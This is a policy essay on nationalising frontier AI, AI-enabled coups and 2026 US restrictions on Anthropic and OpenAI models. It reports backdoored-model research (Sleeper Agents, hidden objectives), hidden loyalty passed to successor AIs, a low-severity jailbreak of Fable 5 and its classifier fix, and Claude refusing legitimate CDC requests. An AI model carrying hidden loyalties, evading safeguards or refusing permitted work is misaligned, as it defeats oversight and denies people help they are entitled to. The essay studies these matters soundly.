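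Extreme security also has drawbacks. Katzke and Futerman warn that close surveillance and computers cut off from outside networks could discourage talented people from joining, and that even the Manhattan Project leaked. They also argue that effective security could be dangerous, because if China can't keep up by stealing from the project, it may decide that it has to use force.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They think rivals would use force or sabotage against a government AI project. They imagine an American project that sends chips and researchers to a compound in the desert. They expect that the compound would be easy to see by satellite and that many of the researchers would have to be Chinese nationals,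 because so many of the best researchers are.

They expect China's response to escalate. Its spies would first find out what the project was doing. Insiders or hackers might then secretly corrupt the training so that the finished model was mediocre. If that failed, China could launch cyberattacks on the cooling systems or nearby power plants and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War idea of mutual assured destruction, because any country that tried for a monopoly would have to expect sabotage. The paper estimates that building the data centres underground would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and spies could still get in.

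The threat works only if a rival notices the project in time, can disable enough of it, and accepts the risk of American retaliation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites analysts who disagree about whether the threat would deter anyone. It also warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war.

The danger of sabotage applies to private companies as well as to a government project. Hendrycks and colleagues say that several companies are already trying to build superintelligence, so a government that feared American dominance would have reason to sabotage them. A single project would probably look more threatening, because the state would openly back it, and it would give an attacker fewer targets. But companies working separately would also need protection.

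Hendrycks and his co-authors oppose a monopoly but want governments to withhold some AI. They propose tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights, and keeping terrorists from getting systems that could help make biological weapons. They expect the major powers to have powerful AI and to restrain one another.

### Concentrated power

Competing AI developers check one another. Each employs people who understand the technology well enough to spot misconduct at the others, and has a commercial reason to expose it. Each also has to sell its best models to keep up, which gives the public access to them. Hadshar and Davidson point out that a single project would remove both checks. It would also bring developers closer to the government, because a president can supervise one project more closely than several. A few people inside it might then have AI that nobody else could match, and could use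 it to seize power.

Katzke and Futerman add that an American project built quickly and in secret could end democracy at home even if it worked as intended. If superintelligence could overpower foreign armies, whoever controlled it could also overpower the rest of the country. They argue that this undermines a common reason for wanting the United States to win the race, the fear that a Chinese victory would spread dictatorship.

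Congress could try to prevent this through rules that forbid the project to lobby politicians or invest in media companies, and that let several private firms adapt its models and sell access to them. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would survive, because a powerful project can ignore a rule more easily than a company can ignore its competitors. They suggest a narrower design, in which the project only trains and safety-tests the basic models and must share versions close to its best with private companies.

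Concern about concentrated power is a reason to prefer several projects to one, but only if they stay roughly equal. If one company used its AI to improve AI faster than its rivals could follow, it might hold as much power as a single government project would, without being answerable to voters. To prevent this, Hadshar and Davidson suggest requiring the leading company to offer cheap hosted access to models close to its best. It would also have to sell competitors the weights of any model trained with a tenth as much effective computing power as its most advanced one.

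Their best guess is that a single project would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though they call the overall answer "very unclear". They put the chance of catastrophe from AI with goals its makers did not intend at less than 10 per cent, lower than many researchers' estimates. Critics who worry more about losing control have replied that every extra project is another chance to build an AI nobody can control, and that a slow, centralised project might be an advantage. The two sides therefore disagree partly about whether an AI escaping its makers' control is more likely than people using an obedient one to rule.

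### Soft nationalisation

Some people accept the arguments against a single project but think one is inevitable. Training might become so expensive that only one developer can afford it, or the government might consider AI too important to leave to companies. Hadshar and Davidson are not convinced. They calculate that if the revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two developers can split the market and both make money. Governments also have other ways to get involved, such as defence contracts.

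Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke described many of these in *Soft Nationalization*. The term means using powers short of full ownership to get particular kinds of control. Cheng and Katzke list thirteen sets of measures, most of which run from mild to severe:

| What the government controls | Mild measure | Severe measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight | Monitoring data from the company | Permanent government staff inside it |
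| Management | Official advisers | Approving or appointing executives |
| Research | A contract for one piece of work | Moving key teams into a federal agency |
| Training | Reports on large training runs | A ban on runs above a set size |
| Customers | A list of major customers | A government agency as sole distributor |
| Staff | Security clearances | Government employment of key researchers |
| Ownership | A stake of 10 to 25 per cent | Buying the whole company |

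These measures differ greatly in how much they withhold from the public. A company with a defence contract can still sell its models to everyone else. Government staff inside a company learn what it is building but may have no power to stop a release. A minority stake gives the government some influence. A "golden share", which carries a veto over major decisions, could let the government block a release without owning much of the company. If a government agency became the only distributor, officials would decide who could use the models, even if private investors still owned the developer.

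Cheng and Katzke imagined three scenarios with increasingly harsh government measures. In the first, China and Saudi Arabia hire away hundreds of leading researchers in 2027, and the United States restricts where such researchers may travel and work. In the second, set in 2029, China makes a breakthrough in autonomous weapons, and the US government puts its representatives on AI companies' boards. The government buys a company outright only in the third, set in 2035, when a start-up's AI makes it easy to design exceptionally deadly viruses.

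*Soft Nationalization* argued that total nationalisation was unlikely because the companies were enormous and their AI work was closely tied to the rest of their business. One reader objected in the paper's online discussion that a sufficiently frightened government would find a way round the legal and economic obstacles. An author replied that a government can control the uses it cares about without owning the company. He also expected political alarm to build over several years, during which officials would try milder measures first.

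The restrictions of 2026 largely fit that prediction. The administration used an export order and requests to companies, and ownership of the developers did not change. But Cheng and Katzke had also expected Washington to avoid measures that held back American AI research and development. The June order took two leading American models off sale for more than two weeks, though it did not bar Anthropic from developing new ones.

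### Ownership and confiscation in 2026

Anthropic's decision in April 2026 to hold back Mythos Preview revived public discussion of nationalisation, according to Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute. By then much of the argument was about who should own AI companies and share their profits. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public should own half of the largest ones. News reports in early June said that senior Trump administration officials had held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about acquiring shares or sharing profits. The reported talks did not amount to a plan to merge the developers.

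Thierer opposes even partial ownership because officials would have to choose which firms and technical approaches to support. He would rather deal with risks through general regulation and raise money through broad taxes. His argument is strongest against large stakes with voting rights. A small non-voting stake would give officials little power to direct research or withhold a model, but it could still give the government a financial interest in companies it was supposed to regulate. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it had to both promote nuclear power and keep it safe.

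In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, the journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026) goes much further, calling for the government to use the Defense Production Act to seize the AI companies without paying their owners. He wrote the article on 2 November after readers mistook an earlier column for a bailout proposal. He wanted to rule out the kind of heavy compensation France paid owners when it nationalised industries in the 1980s. He argues that a few untrustworthy executives control a weapon of mass destruction and that the public has a right to take it from them.

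As evidence, Ackerman cites researchers at the companies who say AI could kill everyone. He also claims that Anthropic thinks a model should be allowed to kill or seriously injure up to 50 people, because its draft bill would let regulators block a release only above that level of harm. That is a hostile reading, since a threshold for blocking a release does not make smaller harms lawful. His complaint that the public cannot see inside the companies is stronger, and people who favour regulation often share it. But confiscation would not by itself let the public see more. It would transfer control from executives to officials, who could keep the same secrets and would no longer have private competitors to expose them.

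Confiscation would also face serious legal obstacles. The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* says nationalisation would need Congress's approval, whereas a president can change export controls or use emergency economic powers without it. The Cairo Review expects any move to total state control in the United States or China to depend on how dangerous each government thinks AI is and how suddenly AI improves.

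## What exclusive use of AI could let a government do

Critics of a single government project worry especially about exclusive use, in which a small group uses AI abilities that nobody outside it can match or inspect. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) explains how such a group might seize power, even in an established democracy. Other writers describe a slower change in which, without any plot, the government comes to need its citizens less and so has less reason to serve them.

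### Why rulers need people to obey them

*AI-enabled coups* starts from the fact that even dictators need soldiers to use force and civil servants to carry out decisions. Any of these people can refuse, delay or warn others. On 3 December 2024 the South Korean president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, 190 members got in and voted to end martial law, and Yoon agreed to lift it about six hours after declaring it. When the Constitutional Court removed him the following April, it said that citizens' resistance and the passive conduct of soldiers and police had made the vote possible.

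Soldiers often do obey, and plotters have carried out more than 200 successful coups since 1950. But the plotters had to recruit people who might betray them, and AI could make many of those people unnecessary.

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier, one of which is AI loyal to a single leader. If a general orders 10,000 soldiers to fire on a crowd, some may refuse, but 10,000 drones running the same software will probably all obey or all refuse. The outcome therefore depends largely on whose orders the software is designed to put first and whether it is designed to put the law above them. This loyalty could be open, because officials could describe it as respect for the chain of command.

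A developer could also give an AI a hidden loyalty to one person while it appeared to serve everyone. If that AI helped to build its successors, it could pass the loyalty on. Researchers have shown that models can hide simpler kinds of behaviour. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave it as 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In 2025, Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded, and the fourth, which could only query the hosted model, failed. Neither experiment involved loyalty to a person, and misbehaving on cue is much simpler than judging when a coup would succeed.

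The remaining danger is that a government could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and breaking into computers. Other people could use similar systems to spot a plot or secure their own networks, but a government monopoly would deny them that defence.

### An imaginary coup, step by step

Wiblin (2025), in *Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group*, distinguishes three routes to power. Plotters could take over an existing army, build their own force of machines, or win office and then dismantle the checks on it. In this imaginary case, an elected president weakens those checks and then uses the army:

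1. The president merges the leading AI developers into one classified project, citing theft and the race with China. Only she and a few aides can use the newest model without monitoring.
2. They use it to work out which officials would resist her, find legal grounds for replacing them and write messages to win over wavering politicians.
3. Government agencies replace many of their staff with AI that follows her instructions. It can monitor opponents and open investigations without a human official having to agree.
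4. The army buys large numbers of autonomous drones and robots. Their software treats the president's orders as final, even if a court has ruled them illegal.
5. She loses an election and refuses to leave. The machines occupy a few important buildings and stop human soldiers from intervening.
6. Workers go on strike, but AI keeps enough of the economy running for her to ignore them.

The early steps have partial precedents. In June 2026 officials approved which companies could use GPT-5.6, although they did so openly and the restriction lasted less than two weeks. Government agencies also already use AI. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation among the military's uses of Anthropic's model Claude.

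The later steps are conjecture. No army has replaced most of its soldiers with machines, and there is no public evidence that anyone has used AI to stage a coup. A president who stopped at the third step could still do great damage, because surveillance and selective prosecution do not require replacing soldiers with machines.

### What might stop it

Rival agencies could check one another if each had its own AI, so Davidson and colleagues want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. But American agencies sometimes act together when the president gives an order. After Trump told them in a social media post in February 2026 to stop using Anthropic's products, several cut off access within days. This is only weak evidence of how they would act in a coup, since an official who would cancel a software contract might well refuse to help overthrow the constitution.

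Courts can declare an order illegal, but they depend on other people to enforce their rulings. If AI did most of an agency's work, a ruling might have little effect unless the AI obeyed the law. Some researchers therefore propose training government AI to refuse illegal orders, whoever gives them.

The federal system would also hinder a plotter, who would still have to deal with fifty state governments after seizing Washington. American states run elections and have their own police, and governors command the National Guard unless the president calls it into federal service. But the states would be in a much weaker position if only the federal government had advanced AI and could use it to disable their communications.

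Another objection is that AI is not reliable enough. Anthropic told the Pentagon that its model Claude could not yet be trusted with lethal autonomous warfare. This is a good reason to doubt that a coup of this kind is imminent, but a weaker reason to doubt that one could happen later, because armies have a strong incentive to make autonomous weapons reliable.

Some critics argue that private companies are just as dangerous. Davidson and colleagues partly agree, and list the leaders of AI projects among the most likely plotters, alongside heads of state and military officials. An executive controls how a model is trained and is well placed to give it a hidden loyalty, while a president has an army, police and the legal power to forbid competition. While the two are separate, each has some ability to expose or restrain the other. The danger from companies is therefore a reason to regulate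 them, but a poor reason to give one person or group both kinds of power.

People who worry more about AI escaping human control than about coups may still have reason to fear a coup. In an online discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argued that a plotter would have to trust AI to seize power and could not easily have people supervise it. An AI with its own goals might then keep the power for itself.

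### A government that needs its citizens less

In the 2024 fiscal year, personal income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 per cent of US federal revenue. A government that depends on this money has a reason to keep people healthy, educated and employed, even if its leaders care little about them. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AI could remove this reason by doing most of the work. They compare this to the "resource curse", in which rulers funded by oil or minerals neglect people whose labour and taxes they do not need. The income from a state AI monopoly would go straight to the government, as it does from a state oil company.

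*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument beyond taxes. Economies and governments serve people partly because they need workers, customers, voters and soldiers. A company might sensibly replace an employee with cheaper AI, and an army might replace a soldier to save his life. After enough of these decisions, ordinary people could have little influence left, although nobody intended that result. The effects would also reinforce one another, because people who lost their income would have less political influence, and so less chance of changing the policies that caused the loss.

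Researchers disagree about whether the resource curse exists. Michael Ross found in 2001 that states dependent on oil tended to be less democratic. A 2011 study by Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resource wealth to make them more authoritarian. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it remained one. Democracies also spend heavily on pensioners, who vote, though most no longer work.

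These examples suggest that strong institutions can survive when a government gets much of its money from sources other than taxpayers. But every country so far, including Norway and the harshest oil states, has needed human police, soldiers and officials, so history cannot show whether elections alone would protect people. The argument is most persuasive for countries that are already undemocratic, where rulers could use AI to avoid making concessions to workers or taxpayers.

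### Use that outsiders cannot see

Voters, judges and journalists can object to a use of AI only if they know about it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception and other dangers, examined the risks of models that are used only inside the company that built them. A developer might use its best model to speed up its own AI research, use the improved model to go faster still, and gain a large lead while its public products changed little. Apollo warned that the developer might lose control of such a system or gain power that no democratic institution could check. This scenario depends on AI speeding up research a great deal, but a much smaller lead could be enough to mislead the public about what AI can do.

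Private developers have some reasons to reveal their progress, since they need customers and investors. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview without releasing it to the public. A government project would not need customers, and classification would make it a crime for staff to reveal what they had built. Outsiders might notice a large data centre from its electricity use or satellite images, but they could not tell what its computers were doing.

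The military can hide its use of a commercial model even from the company that made it. Anthropic cannot see the instructions that the Pentagon gives Claude. The government version has a monitoring system that scores requests for risk, but Anthropic has no access to the scores and the system cannot block anything.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A private supplier can still refuse certain uses. In early 2026, Anthropic would not let the Pentagon use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Both uses are relevant to the coup argument because autonomous weapons could replace soldiers who might disobey, and automated surveillance could replace the many people a government would otherwise need to watch its opponents.

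The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, under terms that allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that surveillance law had not been written with AI in mind and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill people without human control. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

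The Pentagon believed that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military fights. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with the company, said its leaders had expected the military to call for permission whenever it needed an exception to one of the limits. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an operation. It is undisputed that Amodei told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to that use.

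Hegseth did not carry out his threat to compel Anthropic under the Defense Production Act. Instead, on 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, with up to six months for those that needed time to replace them. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. He relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts:

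| | Federal court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Law Hegseth used | A military procurement law that Congress passed in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Decision | Unlawful (27 August 2026) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September 2026) |
| Was it punishment for speech? | Yes, for criticising the government | No, it followed the failure of contract talks |
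| Position in November 2026 | A permanent injunction blocks the designation | The designation is in force |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had little evidence of a threat. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, but the company could not access a model once the military had installed it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael wrote in an email to Amodei about a contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin also pointed out that the threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security rather than a danger to it.

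The Washington court applied a less demanding standard. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), Hegseth's decision only had to be reasonable, and the majority did not require malicious intent. The judges accepted that Claude might refuse a task during an operation and that people could die as a result. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), criticises this reasoning because it could apply to almost any contractor. The firm asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk if it refused to send staff into a war zone without enough protection.

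On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. They argued that companies would stop setting safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon disliked could lead to a designation. The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree to rehear the case, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

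Anthropic was a limited check on the military. Its restrictions existed only in a contract, and it could not detect or prevent a breach. The Pentagon also had other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. One can reasonably object to relying on companies at all, since nobody elected their executives. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its supplier, but objected to the wider punishment of Anthropic. Still, Anthropic's refusal showed the public what the Pentagon wanted, and a government that owned the only advanced AI would have no outside supplier that could refuse.

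### Harm without bad intent

Officials who withhold AI for good reasons can still make it harder for others to defend their computer systems. Suppose a government keeps a model that is unusually good at finding software flaws and reports what it finds in common products. A hospital with its own specialised software would get little help, because officials might never examine that software and the hospital could not use the model to check it. The former officials who supported Anthropic raised a similar concern about the government's own defences, warning that the designation could stop it from using Mythos. However, news reports in April said that the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using the model.

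Withholding can delay science too. In 2022 Google DeepMind published predicted structures for more than 200 million proteins, and biologists have since used them in research that did not involve DeepMind. A government that kept a similar model for biological defence would probably miss many of those uses, because its staff would be working on their own problems. Even a partial restriction can hinder research. In 2025 the general version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. The agency told Anthropic, which helped restore access, but scientists could not ask for access to a model they did not know existed.

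Secrecy also makes official claims hard to verify. If only the government has a model, it can say that the model is too dangerous to release or has discovered a foreign threat, and nobody outside can run the same test. Officials may believe the claim and still be wrong, especially if outside researchers have never been able to look for the model's mistakes. Outsiders could test Michael's warning about Anthropic's access to Claude because the company knew how the military had installed the model. Anthropic gave evidence in court, and the government dropped the claim. With a secret state model, everyone with that knowledge would work for the government or its contractors.

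## United States restrictions on new models, April to December 2026

In April, Anthropic itself imposed the first restriction of 2026 by limiting Claude Mythos Preview to its Project Glasswing partners. The company's warnings about the model's cyberattack abilities alarmed officials in Washington. David Sacks, an investor who co-leads President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, later blamed the scare on Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who he said had "basically said that he had created a cyber weapon called Mythos" (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). Sacks conceded that there was some truth in it.

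Press reports that spring said the White House opposed giving Mythos Preview to more organisations. If so, access was limited both by Anthropic, which was withholding the model from the public, and by the government, which was discouraging Anthropic from sharing it with more partners.

### The executive order of 2 June

Trump was due to sign an order on AI and security on 21 May. He postponed it, reportedly after calls from Sacks and other technology leaders, because he did not like "certain aspects" of the draft. *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the order he signed on 2 June was narrower.

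Executive Order 14409 gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework for up to 30 days of early government access to models, and a classified test to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer could ask for a ruling on whether a model was covered while still developing it, and would later work with officials to choose which partners got early access. The order set no standard for deciding when a model could be released to the public.

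He also wanted some organisations to get more access. The Department of Homeland Security had 30 days to issue guidance to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". These organisations rarely have many security staff, so they might gain more from a capable model than a large bank would.

The order's promise not to create a mandatory licence applied only to its section on frontier models and did not limit any department's existing legal powers. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to require a licence.

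### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Glasswing partners. Anthropic received a letter about both models from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5.21 pm Washington time that Friday.

Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026) quotes the letter's main demand. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for an individual licence before it exported either model to any country or gave it to any foreign person, wherever that person was. The requirement included deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign persons inside the United States that the law treats as exports to their home countries. Anthropic therefore needed a licence to let a French engineer use the models in San Francisco, even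 if the engineer was its own employee. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* relayed a Bloomberg report about the letter, including the threat of criminal charges.

Lutnick did not tell Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the order took effect immediately, which left the company no time to find a way to sort its users by nationality, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic might have kept a few well-known American organisations connected, but each would have had to keep its foreign employees away from the models. Because criminal charges were possible, a complete shutdown was the cautious choice. Anthropic's older models stayed available.

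Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported the next day that an American official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter. The department had cited two provisions of export law, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 18 June, members of the House of Representatives questioned this use of the provisions, telling Lutnick in *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (Rep. Liccardo's office, 2026) that he appeared to be applying export controls to AI in a significant new way.

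### Two accounts of the danger

The reason Lutnick gave in writing was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published the same evening, Anthropic gave a different account of what had prompted the letter. The company complained that Lutnick had given no specific details. It understood that officials had learned of a jailbreak for Fable 5, and said they had described it only verbally. The jailbreak essentially consisted of asking Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws.

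Smaller AI systems called classifiers check requests to Fable 5 and its answers. They block plainly dangerous requests, such as one for a chain of programs that would break into a computer. They also block ambiguous ones, such as a request to search for flaws, which could come from a defender or an attacker. Anthropic added a "safety margin", so the classifiers also block many requests that are probably harmless. A jailbreak that only unlocks requests in this margin gives an attacker little help. The worst kind is a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic said nobody had found one for Fable 5.

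On 30 June Anthropic said that researchers at Amazon, a major backer of the company, had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. All eight models it listed for the exploit test, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the demonstration. Anthropic concluded that Amazon's technique had revealed nothing that only Mythos could do.

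Anthropic had an interest in this conclusion, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. But Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook who now works for an AI security company, reached a similar view after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He told reporters that every risk he had found also existed in publicly available models, including Chinese ones, and that almost nobody in the cybersecurity industry believed the order had a factual basis.

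These tests are good evidence that the reported jailbreak was minor, but they cannot show that Fable 5 was safe from others. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, and an official could reasonably have treated Amazon's report as a warning. Anthropic replied that no developer can rule out jailbreaks, so recalling every model with a narrow one would stop nearly all new releases.

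The official account and the company's can both be true, because foreign spies would have had more use for Fable 5 if they could get past its safeguards. But neither account fully explains the order's scope. Concern about Chinese and Russian intelligence does not require denying access to British hospitals. Nor is a jailbreak of Fable 5 a reason to withdraw Mythos 5, which already had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners. Officials may have had further evidence that they kept secret.

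### How access came back

Freifeld reported for Reuters that Anthropic's technical staff met officials online almost every day after the order and were due at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick allowed a limited return of Mythos 5. In a letter quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he wrote that the department had assessed the "diversion risks" and that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations on an attached list. Anthropic described these organisations as a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers.

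This permission also covered foreign employees of the listed organisations and of Anthropic, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). Without this extension, a bank on the list would have had to separate its security staff by nationality.

Fable 5 remained unavailable, although it was the safer version. It was for the general public, so officials had to rely on its safeguards, whereas the department could approve each Mythos 5 user by name.

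Anthropic therefore trained a new classifier while working with the government. The classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, but it also blocked harmless requests more often during ordinary programming. Fable 5 passed blocked requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had tried both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. If that is accurate, the department's own experts thought well even of the safeguards in place when Lutnick sent his first letter.

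Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that Lutnick reserved the right to restore the restrictions if the company broke these commitments or circumstances changed. Bove (2026) called the result a "fragile truce" in the Fortune article *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

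Anthropic also publicly promised to give officials earlier access to models that advanced the frontier in areas relevant to national security, lend them staff and computing power for testing, and tell them promptly about serious jailbreaks. Officials kept a say in who received Mythos 5 even after the controls had ended and Lutnick had given up the licence requirement, as Anthropic was still coordinating with the government on which other Glasswing partners, American and foreign, should get the model.

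The company also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks, so that governments would have an agreed basis for deciding when to act. The draft has four criteria:

- how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people can find it

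On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score very low on the first criterion. It would probably score low on the second, since it involved only routine defensive work. It might score higher on the other two, because it seems to have needed little more than a plain request. The scale would not have settled the argument in June unless both sides had also agreed on how to weight the criteria.

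### Side effects of the June order

The order disrupted the work of people it was not meant to stop. The Glasswing partners lost access to Mythos 5, which they were using to find and repair flaws. Parts of the NSA reportedly lost access too, although the agency's director decides which models count as covered frontier models. Axios reported that the loss of access also weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world.

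Other departments had little chance to warn Lutnick about such problems. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order had not gone through an interagency review. He said the law did not require one (S&P Global, 2026). A review would have delayed the order, which matters if a threat is urgent, but it might have let the NSA or the Pentagon explain which of their staff and contractors used the models.

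Some European lawmakers called the American power to shut off access a "kill switch" and argued that the European Union needed its own AI. The same concern had helped persuade Europeans to build the Galileo satellite navigation system. A European frontier model would take years and might never be built, but Europeans could use Chinese open-weight models immediately.

### GPT-5.6 and selective access

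OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 Sol while Anthropic's models were off sale. Sam Altman spoke to Lutnick about the release on 24 June, after weeks of talks between AI companies and officials. Two days later, OpenAI launched the model only for the roughly 20 customers the administration had approved. OpenAI did not name them at the time.

OpenAI accepted the limits as the best route to a wider release within weeks, but said publicly that it did not want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default. Altman posted that the process was not quite what the company thought optimal. Meanwhile, OpenAI worked with officials on what it called "a repeatable process for future model releases".

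OpenAI said that Sol was better at helping people find and fix flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that it did not cross the company's risk threshold. But OpenAI also said that the model might pose unforeseen risks, especially in combination with other tools, and that this was one reason for a phased release. That makes its decision look more voluntary than the objection alone suggests. Still, OpenAI had been planning an open launch, and a phased release does not require the government to choose the customers.

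Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, criticised the administration for deciding company by company who could use a new model. "No law. No process. No oversight," she said. The executive order had described a process for choosing trusted partners, but officials had not finished designing it and had published no criteria that a rejected customer could cite.

The argument over who chose the customers continued after officials approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on 8 July. On 17 July CNBC reported, citing two unnamed people, that officials were now deciding which organisations could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Constantin (2026), relaying the story in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, wrote that the companies had previously chosen the members of Project Glasswing and OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme themselves,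 but that both lists now needed government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle.

The White House replied that the programme was voluntary and that it did not approve releases. This did not quite contradict CNBC's sources, whose claim was about who received a model, because officials can choose the users even if a company joins voluntarily. OpenAI had also said on the record that the administration approved its customers for GPT-5.6, so for that model at least the claim does not depend on unnamed sources. It is less certain that officials could veto every later addition to the two lists.

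### What the restrictions cost and what they prevented

The restrictions that the government imposed or requested in June were short:

| Model | Who went without it | For how long | Who decided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fable 5 | Everyone | 19 days, 12 June to 1 July | The Commerce Department for foreign nationals, which led Anthropic to cut off Americans too |
| Mythos 5 | All the partners who had it | 14 days, 12 to 26 June, for organisations on the approved list, and longer for others | The same |
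| GPT-5.6 | Everyone except about 20 customers | 12 days, from 26 June until officials approved a broad launch on 8 July | OpenAI, at the government's request |

The table leaves out Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from the public by its own choice.

There is no public evidence that any of these restrictions prevented an attack. The clearest benefit is the new classifier for Fable 5, which Anthropic could have trained without a shutdown, though perhaps less quickly. Taking the model offline also ensured that nobody could use the technique in the meantime. The value of that depends on whether the technique was dangerous. If the eight other models could do the same things, an attacker could have used one of them instead.

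The limited release of GPT-5.6 might have done more good, because about 20 organisations had 12 days to look for flaws before potential attackers got the model. Neither OpenAI nor the government has published how many flaws those organisations fixed. The benefit would also depend on whose systems they were protecting, since a software maker that repairs a widely used product protects all its customers, whereas a bank that checks its own network mainly protects itself.

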